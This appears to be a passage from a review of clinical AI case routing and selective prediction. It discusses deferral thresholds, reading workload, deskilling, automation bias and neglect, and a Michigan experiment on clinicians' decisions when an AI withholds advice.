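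The size of the effect in a real triage queue is much less certain. In both mammography experiments, half of the cases on the high-prevalence list had cancer, compared with about 2% in AITIC's queue. Evans and colleagues raised the prevalence from 0.3% to 1% by inserting their own cases, and thought this rise was too small to matter. In AITIC, readers found more cancers and recalled more women from the examinations that the AI passed on, which is consistent with the effect, but the AI's support during reading could also explain these results.

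#### Can better reading make up for the unread cancers?

If radiologists find more cancers when the queue is smaller and a larger share of its examinations show cancer, this could offset the cancers missed in examinations that no one reads. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, calculate how large that improvement would have to be. They used AI scores for 114,229 past American mammograms, of which 7.6 per 1,000 came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

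| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations left unread | 36% | 75% |
| Unread cancers that radiologists had originally caught | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers in the queue that radiologists had originally missed | 129 | 66 |
| Share of those missed cancers they must now catch to break even | 23% | Impossible |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations in the queue | 11 | 22 |

At the higher threshold, even perfect reading of the queue would not make up for the unread cancers. At the lower one, radiologists would have to catch nearly a quarter of the cancers they used to miss to make up for them. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an example and stress that the true figure is unknown. The prevalence effect alone seems unlikely to produce that much improvement, since the queue is only slightly richer in cancer than the original caseload. Radiologists might also improve because they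 have fewer cases to read, or because they know that the AI left these cases for them.

#### A list of almost nothing but normal mammograms

Sorting cases without removing any can leave radiologists with a list that contains very few cancers. Those in PRAIM's AI group could read the examinations tagged as normal one after another, and they found only about one cancer in every 7,700 of them. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. This may be one reason why the radiologists found fewer cancers in these examinations than the control group's rate predicted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that mixing in known cancers to keep radiologists alert did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

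### When deferrals arrive faster than anyone can read them

A threshold that works well on past data can still overwhelm the people who receive the deferred cases. Suppose an AI assesses 50 X-rays an hour and defers 16% of them, so that 8 an hour go to a radiologist who can read 10. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to finished report is

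1 / (cases the radiologist can read per hour − cases arriving per hour)

The average time for a patient's case is 1 / (10 − 8), or half an hour. If coverage falls from 84% to 81%, 9.5 cases arrive each hour and the average time quadruples to two hours, though the change in coverage would be barely noticeable in a study of accuracy.

Larger changes are possible when a system moves to a new hospital. The model for sepsis deaths described in the previous section flagged patients about 31% more often elsewhere than where its developers trained it. The same percentage increase here would send the radiologist 10.5 cases an hour, and the queue would keep growing until someone added staff or changed the threshold.

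Bursts of deferrals cause trouble even when the average is manageable. If a faulty scanner produces 30 extra deferrals at once, the radiologist in this example needs about 15 hours to clear them, because 8 new cases arrive each hour and the backlog shrinks by only 2. Such delays matter less in breast screening, where radiologists can read in batches days later, than in an emergency department.

Early deferral methods mostly ignored staffing, as *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out. Its own method accounts for limited human capacity but assumes that the humans are always right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) allows for imperfect experts and divides the cases into batches, such as working days. The hospital sets the maximum number of cases each expert can take in each batch, and the system assigns cases within those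 limits. Daily limits matter because a limit of 1,000 cases a month would still allow 200 on one Monday.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods with workload limits learn from a fixed set of past cases. It proposes learning how well each person or model performs while the system runs. However, its workload limits apply over the long run, so they offer less protection against overload on a single day.

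*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which concerns language models backed by human experts, instead makes the penalty for deferring depend on the state of the system. In Chow's rule, this would mean raising c as the queue grows. If a long queue raised c from 0.2 to 0.35, the system would defer only when the probability of disease was between 0.35 and 0.65, rather than 0.2 and 0.8. A patient with a probability of 0.3 would then see a specialist on a quiet day but be cleared by software on a busy one. This may be the best use of specialists' limited time, but it would be hard to explain to a patient whose disease the software missed. A hospital that wants to avoid this difference in treatment has to keep the threshold fixed and have enough specialists for its busiest periods.

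### An unbroken run of difficult cases

At PRAIM's reading speeds, a radiologist gets through about 71 examinations an hour, 29 of which have no "normal" tag. If the tagged examinations are removed, the radiologist reads 54 untagged ones an hour, which means fewer images but nearly twice as many difficult judgements.

Whether this harder mix of examinations is more tiring over a day depends on how the hospital uses the time saved. If radiologists stop earlier or move to other work, the number of difficult examinations they read does not rise. If the hospital fills the time with more screening, they read far more difficult examinations, without the easy ones that used to come in between. PRAIM and AITIC did not test whether those easy examinations give radiologists a useful rest.

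*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a system that models clinicians' accuracy as varying with workload. It bases each decision on the new case and how much work the clinician has already done. The system is designed to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the share it defers between a lower and an upper limit. Those limits count cases, so a difficult mammogram counts the same as an easy one. This probably underestimates the strain of a queue made up mostly of difficult cases.

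Receiving only some of the cases may also benefit people. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had 196 people classify images. Participants performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated images to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The researchers attribute this to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. The participants were not clinicians working through a long shift, so the result may not carry over to a reading room. Still, it suggests that hospitals should measure how clinicians respond to a new mix of cases before assuming that it will wear them out.

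### Learning and keeping the skill

Trainees usually start with straightforward cases, which case routing removes. In breast screening, the loss may be modest. About 98% of the examinations in AITIC's queue did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a trainee would still see plenty of normal breasts, and would find a cancer three times as often. But the AI found these normal examinations hard to clear, and a trainee who sees no other normal examinations could get a distorted idea of what normal looks like.

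Most research on AI and training concerns a different use, in which software marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with such software later did better on quality measures. These trainees had help with every patient, so the study provides little evidence about trainees who never see the easy patients.

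#### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021 (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before and 22.4% after (95% confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

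Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The patients seen before and after the software was introduced also differed, and adjusting for the known differences may not have been enough. In their reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive test.

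A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
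| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group's apparent lasting improvement almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found polyps least often before AI did few colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's estimate was 31% lower. The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss of that size unlikely in its own setting but does not rule out a smaller one.

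The two studies also addressed slightly different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the loss would matter most on the first day of an AI outage.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and did not count the Norwegian trial. The evidence for lasting harm is therefore weak, and none of it comes from case routing. Doctors who use polyp software still examine every patient, whereas case routing takes some patients away completely. Radiologists would keep practising on difficult mammograms, so they would be more likely to lose speed and confidence with the easy ones. That would become a problem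 if the software failed and the whole caseload came back at once.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who hand over part of a task can put the attention to better use, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In a letter published alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees.

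A screening programme with case routing could give radiologists much of this practice by sending them a random sample of the examinations that the AI had cleared. In AITIC, having two radiologists read 5% of those examinations would have added about 2,000 readings and lowered the reduction in readings from 64% to 60%.

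## How clinicians use AI advice when they see it

The case for withholding some of an AI's advice depends on how clinicians use the advice they see. Researchers have found that clinicians often follow wrong advice and often gain little from advice that is more accurate than their own judgement.

### Following wrong advice

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues deliberately showed clinicians predictions from biased models. According to The Hospitalist, the 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half also saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

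Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop, even though they made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that, for patients over 80, relied on low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

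A biased prediction therefore reduced accuracy by about 2.6 times as much as an ordinary one increased it. On these figures, withholding a group of predictions improves accuracy if at least 28% of them are as harmful as the biased ones. Even a fairly crude filter might meet that threshold, but the calculation assumes that clinicians return to their baseline accuracy when they see no advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a larger effect among radiologists. They asked 27 of them to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed suggested grades that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly:

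| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the loss of good advice, since the study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. A wrong grade also does not always change what happens to the patient. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

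In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that long experience fully protects readers from automation bias, and the mammography results suggest that it does not.

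Similar errors have harmed real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and the error led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10%.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's answers

A language model can produce a fluent, confident argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this could worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested the idea directly. However, physicians do follow such wrong advice, even after training.

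In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

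Three of the six recommendations contained no planted errors, so the loss on the other three was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

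A trial in ordinary care found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot from notes written without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but physicians could still have followed the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong, because so few cases would hardly change the notes as a whole.

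### Good advice that brings little benefit

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to a language model while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Distrust may partly explain why access to the model didn't help more, but physicians with little practice at prompting may also never have obtained its best answers.

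*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees. In 18 of them, 64% to 86% of respondents said that a physician who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. The experiments with planted errors suggest that many physicians do neither, perhaps because they see the advice before forming an opinion that could conflict with it.

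#### Measuring how radiologists weigh the evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why accurate advice helps so little. They asked 227 radiologists to assess past chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding. The main analysis covers two findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

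The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. The predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve radiologists' accuracy.

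To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologist's estimates for the same X-ray with and without AI. They modelled the estimate with AI as:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its score is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. The researchers call this "automation neglect".

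For example, suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI then gives a score that is eight times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. The correct odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at only 34%.

Besides showing automation neglect, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own opinion, even though the two overlap because both are based on the same X-ray. This second mistake is why advice sometimes does harm. Automation neglect alone would not explain the harm, since a radiologist who adjusts their opinion too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

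Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%. On its own, this score should make the radiologist more suspicious. But if the radiologist has already seen something worrying, and the AI usually gives such X-rays a much higher score, 30% should make them less suspicious. A radiologist who overlooks this will adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this kind of reversal occurred in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI made radiologists less accurate.

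These results are compatible with automation bias, if that means following wrong advice. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong.

#### Why working together was rarely the best choice

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice depends on the AI's score, the cost of errors and the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient. Radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the prediction.

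When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. The two should therefore work together in few cases. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost all cases if a missed finding costs less than $100. Even if a missed finding is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in only about half the cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI.

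This supports case routing, with the AI's score hidden on the cases it defers. But the conclusion depends on the radiologists combining the evidence incorrectly. If training could fix that, it would be best to show them the AI's prediction on many more cases.

Like the earlier simulations, the calculation relies on readings by radiologists who did not know of any deferral, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that allocating cases could change what radiologists expect about the ones they receive. Their AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and uses only the image. A newer model that also used the patient's history could take over some cases where radiologists now do better.

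### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

In a July 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher on the study of 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for dividing the work between AI and radiologists. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their proposal. In one version, the AI gathers the clinical background from the patient's records, then a radiologist interprets the images. In another, the radiologist starts the diagnosis and the AI drafts the report or suggests follow-up. The version closest to selective prediction is "case allocation", in which the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

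They mainly argue that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. With clear roles, radiologists would not have to decide this for every case, which should reduce both automation bias and automation neglect. In a later talk, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed a more specific rule in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the others, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure themselves. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company.

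*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, concludes that AI performed most consistently as a triage tool or as a second reader under a radiologist's supervision. In these studies, AI improved readers' accuracy, particularly that of less experienced readers, more reliably than it matched their accuracy on its own. The reviewers therefore warn against relying on a negative AI result alone to rule out a serious finding. But 18 of the 21 studies were retrospective and only one was a randomised trial, so the review cannot show whether supervision works in practice.

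Case allocation also shares the main weakness of case routing, because no radiologist checks the AI's confident predictions, even when they are wrong. A radiologist who saw those predictions might follow most of the mistakes, as in the mammography experiment, but would probably catch some. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against expert opinion, which can also miss disease, so their results support hiding uncertain predictions more strongly than they support leaving confident ones unchecked.

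### Dismissed alerts

Some systems interrupt clinicians with a warning instead of showing a prediction on every case. Too many warnings cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians start to dismiss them without much thought. Thirteen of the surveys that Hwang and colleagues reviewed mention workflow problems such as excessive clicks, frequent pop-ups, and screens that do not advance until the user deals with an alert.

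Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject or ignore. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an override. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected about half of the safety-net alerts. By contrast, nurses closed few of COMPOSER's sepsis alerts without answering, but that count leaves out nurses who rejected an alert by answering "no suspected infection".

A high override rate can reflect false alerts rather than fatigue. Most of COMPOSER's alerts in intensive care were false, so staff who judged every alert correctly would have rejected most of them. A better sign of fatigue is that clinicians reject a larger share of correct alerts as the total number of alerts rises. To detect this, a hospital has to find out later which alerts were correct, then compare how often clinicians rejected them when there were many alerts and when there were few.

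Clinicians can also follow alerts too readily. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which incorrect alerts led to more prescribing errors overall. Deferral can help with both problems if it removes mostly false alerts, because clinicians then have fewer alerts to dismiss and fewer that could mislead them.

### Advice before or after a first opinion

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to make clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This seems to weaken the AI's influence, which is a drawback when the AI is right.

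In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) tested both orders of presenting the AI's score with three radiologists and 500 breast ultrasound cases. The radiologists first rated each case alone, then saw the score and could revise their rating. After a four-week break, they read 450 cases with the score beside the image from the start. The table shows how well they ranked malignant cases above benign ones, measured by AUROC.

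| | Alone | AI shown after first rating | AI shown with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

The improvement was statistically significant for all three radiologists when they saw the score with the image, and for none when they saw it afterwards. The AI alone reached 0.865. Barinov and colleagues suggest that people who have already reached a conclusion resist advice that contradicts it. All three radiologists did the readings in the same order, though, so familiarity with the task may have helped the second time. Some of the researchers worked for Koios Medical, an AI company.

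When the radiologists saw the score with the image, they agreed with each other more than each had agreed with their own earlier readings. That could be a problem for double reading, which works partly because two people make different mistakes. If both see the same advice first, they are more likely to miss the same cancer.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that varied when 70 American physicians could use a customised version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave their answers to the AI, which offered its own opinion and a summary of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

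The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. It also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), though this difference was not significant in the main analysis.

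The AI alone scored 87% according to the trial's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Because it was more accurate than the unaided physicians, any order that led them to follow it more closely was likely to look better. The same is true of the ultrasound study. Neither study included deliberate errors in the AI's advice, so neither shows whether forming an opinion first protects clinicians when the AI is wrong. A trial could test this by giving clinicians the same wrong advice in both orders.

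Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but judging from the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced its second opinion anyway. A hospital could avoid this by sending the AI only the case and showing its opinion once the clinician has answered.

AI advice shown after clinicians have made a first judgement can also reassure them without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed the grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

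### Individual differences and the limits of vigilance

The effect of AI advice varies widely between cases and between people, and averages hide this variation. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* cites a radiotherapy study in which AI advice caused no significant shift in decisions overall, although clinicians adjusted about half of their individual decisions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it. That figure alone does not show that AI helped them, because about half would appear to improve by chance even if the advice had no effect. But the researchers also found that radiologists differed in how much weight they gave the AI.

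Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which clinicians would benefit from seeing AI advice. Another analysis found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. In the experiments with wrong suggestions, experience offered some protection against errors, but experienced readers may also gain less from correct advice, so they may not benefit more overall. To tailor advice to each clinician, a hospital would probably have to measure how each one performs with and without it.

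Many safety plans rely on every clinician to stay alert and catch the AI's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, points out that automation bias weakens their ability to do this. Checking an answer properly can also mean redoing the whole task, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify.

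Training and explanations, the usual remedies, have a mixed record. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. Explanations did not protect the clinicians who saw biased predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations also added little. The neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second gain could be due to chance.

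Evidence is mixed on whether warning people about AI errors makes them less likely to follow wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, but its participants were classifying fictitious tissue samples for an invented disease, with no medical knowledge to draw on and no other patients to attend to.

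Warnings about a particular answer may work better than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

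The traffic light directed physicians' attention to doubtful answers, so they did not have to be equally suspicious of all six. But the result depends on the other models detecting the errors, which the researchers had planted. When language models make mistakes on their own, they may make some of the same ones, and a physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

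## What clinicians do when the AI withholds its advice

Clinicians often follow wrong advice from an AI, so hiding that advice should prevent some of their errors. Most calculations of the benefit also assume that clinicians then decide as they would have with no AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. When the AI withheld bad advice, clinicians gave no more unnecessary treatment than they had without AI, but they missed more treatments that patients needed. It is less certain that withholding the advice caused those misses.

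### The Michigan experiment

The University of Michigan team used the records of 45 patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to settle the diagnosis. The correct treatment was antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

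The clinicians, most of them senior hospital physicians, each worked through nine cases in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. For each case, they read the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at the chest X-ray. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely each of the three conditions was, chose treatments, and rated the case's difficulty.

All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see all of the AI's scores and 134 to see the scores with selective prediction, in which the notice "the model defers to you" replaced some of the scores.

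The AI made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each patient, and 75% were correct. The researchers used the correct answers, rather than a real deferral rule, to choose 28 predictions for deferral, affecting 23 patients. Only about 10% of these were correct, and the researchers included them because no real rule would be perfect. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate.

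This design ensures that a poor deferral rule cannot explain the results, but it also makes the hidden advice much worse than a hospital would normally encounter. The ARDS model in the first section was right on 59.6% of the X-rays where its predictions were uncertain, and showing clinicians those predictions would do less harm than showing them ones that are wrong 90% of the time. The experiment therefore probably overstates the benefit of hiding advice. It may still be a fair test of how clinicians respond to the notice, which looks the same whatever the hidden advice is.

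### More missed treatments, with or without the notice

The table gives the results for the 28 selected predictions, from the 2026 revision of the paper.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
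| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Bad AI advice led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding that advice brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments when the AI deferred, compared with 31% on their own.

Differences of a few percentage points mean little here because the confidence intervals are wide and the figures come from statistical models. For missed treatments, the intervals run from 22% to 42% without AI and from 31% to 53% with advice withheld. The increase in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the fall in overall treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. The modelled figures also don't combine like simple percentages. An accuracy of 55% means an overall error rate of 45%, which should fall between the two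 error rates that make it up but is higher than both.

#### The predictions that stayed visible

On the other 107 predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score, and 83% for those who saw the AI defer on some questions. Brown and colleagues had worried that clinicians might ignore advice that appears only sometimes, but the clinicians who saw the AI defer used its advice at least as well as those who saw every score. The experiment cannot show whether they trusted the visible scores too much, because most of those scores were right.

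Combining the two sets of predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with all the advice and 77% with selective prediction. Selective prediction did best, although its rule for withholding advice used the correct answers. The usual simulation would have estimated 79%, because it assumes that clinicians keep their unaided accuracy of 62% on the withheld predictions. On these estimates, the gain over clinicians working alone was about a quarter smaller than expected.

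### Did the notice cause the misses?

Random assignment makes the two AI groups comparable, and they missed almost the same share of needed treatments (41% and 42%). If a hospital already shows clinicians all of an AI's predictions, this experiment gives it no reason to expect more missed treatments after hiding the worst predictions, and it could expect fewer unnecessary treatments.

The evidence that deferral increases misses comes from the comparison with the cases read without AI, which clinicians always read first. They may have been more tired or hurried by the later cases. That would raise misses by a similar amount in both AI groups, as happened here. But tired clinicians would probably also give more unnecessary treatment, and those who saw the notice did not. A third group that read all nine cases without AI would have shown how much the order mattered.

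After collecting the data, the researchers also found that some clinicians had seen the same patient twice because of a fault in how the survey selected cases. Clinicians who remembered a patient may have repeated their earlier decision, so the fault probably made the differences between the settings look smaller.

The two versions of the paper also emphasise different outcomes. The first stressed diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered outcome, which researchers publicly commit to before a study. Accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with bad advice and 64% with the advice withheld, a recovery of 8 of the 10 points lost. The revision puts treatment first, where accuracy recovered by only 5 of the 12 points lost. Treatment matters more to the patient, but changing the emphasis after the results are known makes it easier for a chance finding to become the main result. Missed diagnoses also rose,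 from 39% to 46%, but the revision does not mark that increase as statistically significant.

The survey also required an immediate choice. On a ward, a doctor who is unsure about pneumonia can order another test or re-examine the patient an hour later, so a treatment counted as missed in the survey might only be late. But even a delay can be dangerous in severe infections.

### Experience with decision support

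The researchers also compared subgroups, but the groups were too small to test the differences for statistical significance. The table shows the share of needed treatments that each group missed on the 28 selected predictions.

| | Number | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used decision support | 78 | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Had not used it | 181 | 30% | 43% | 43% |
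| Physicians | 191 | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 66 | 31% | 43% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, the miss rate hardly changed among clinicians who had used decision support before, but it rose by 13 percentage points among those who had not. Overall treatment accuracy recovered fully, to 61%, in the experienced group, but rose only from 52% to 55% in the less experienced group.

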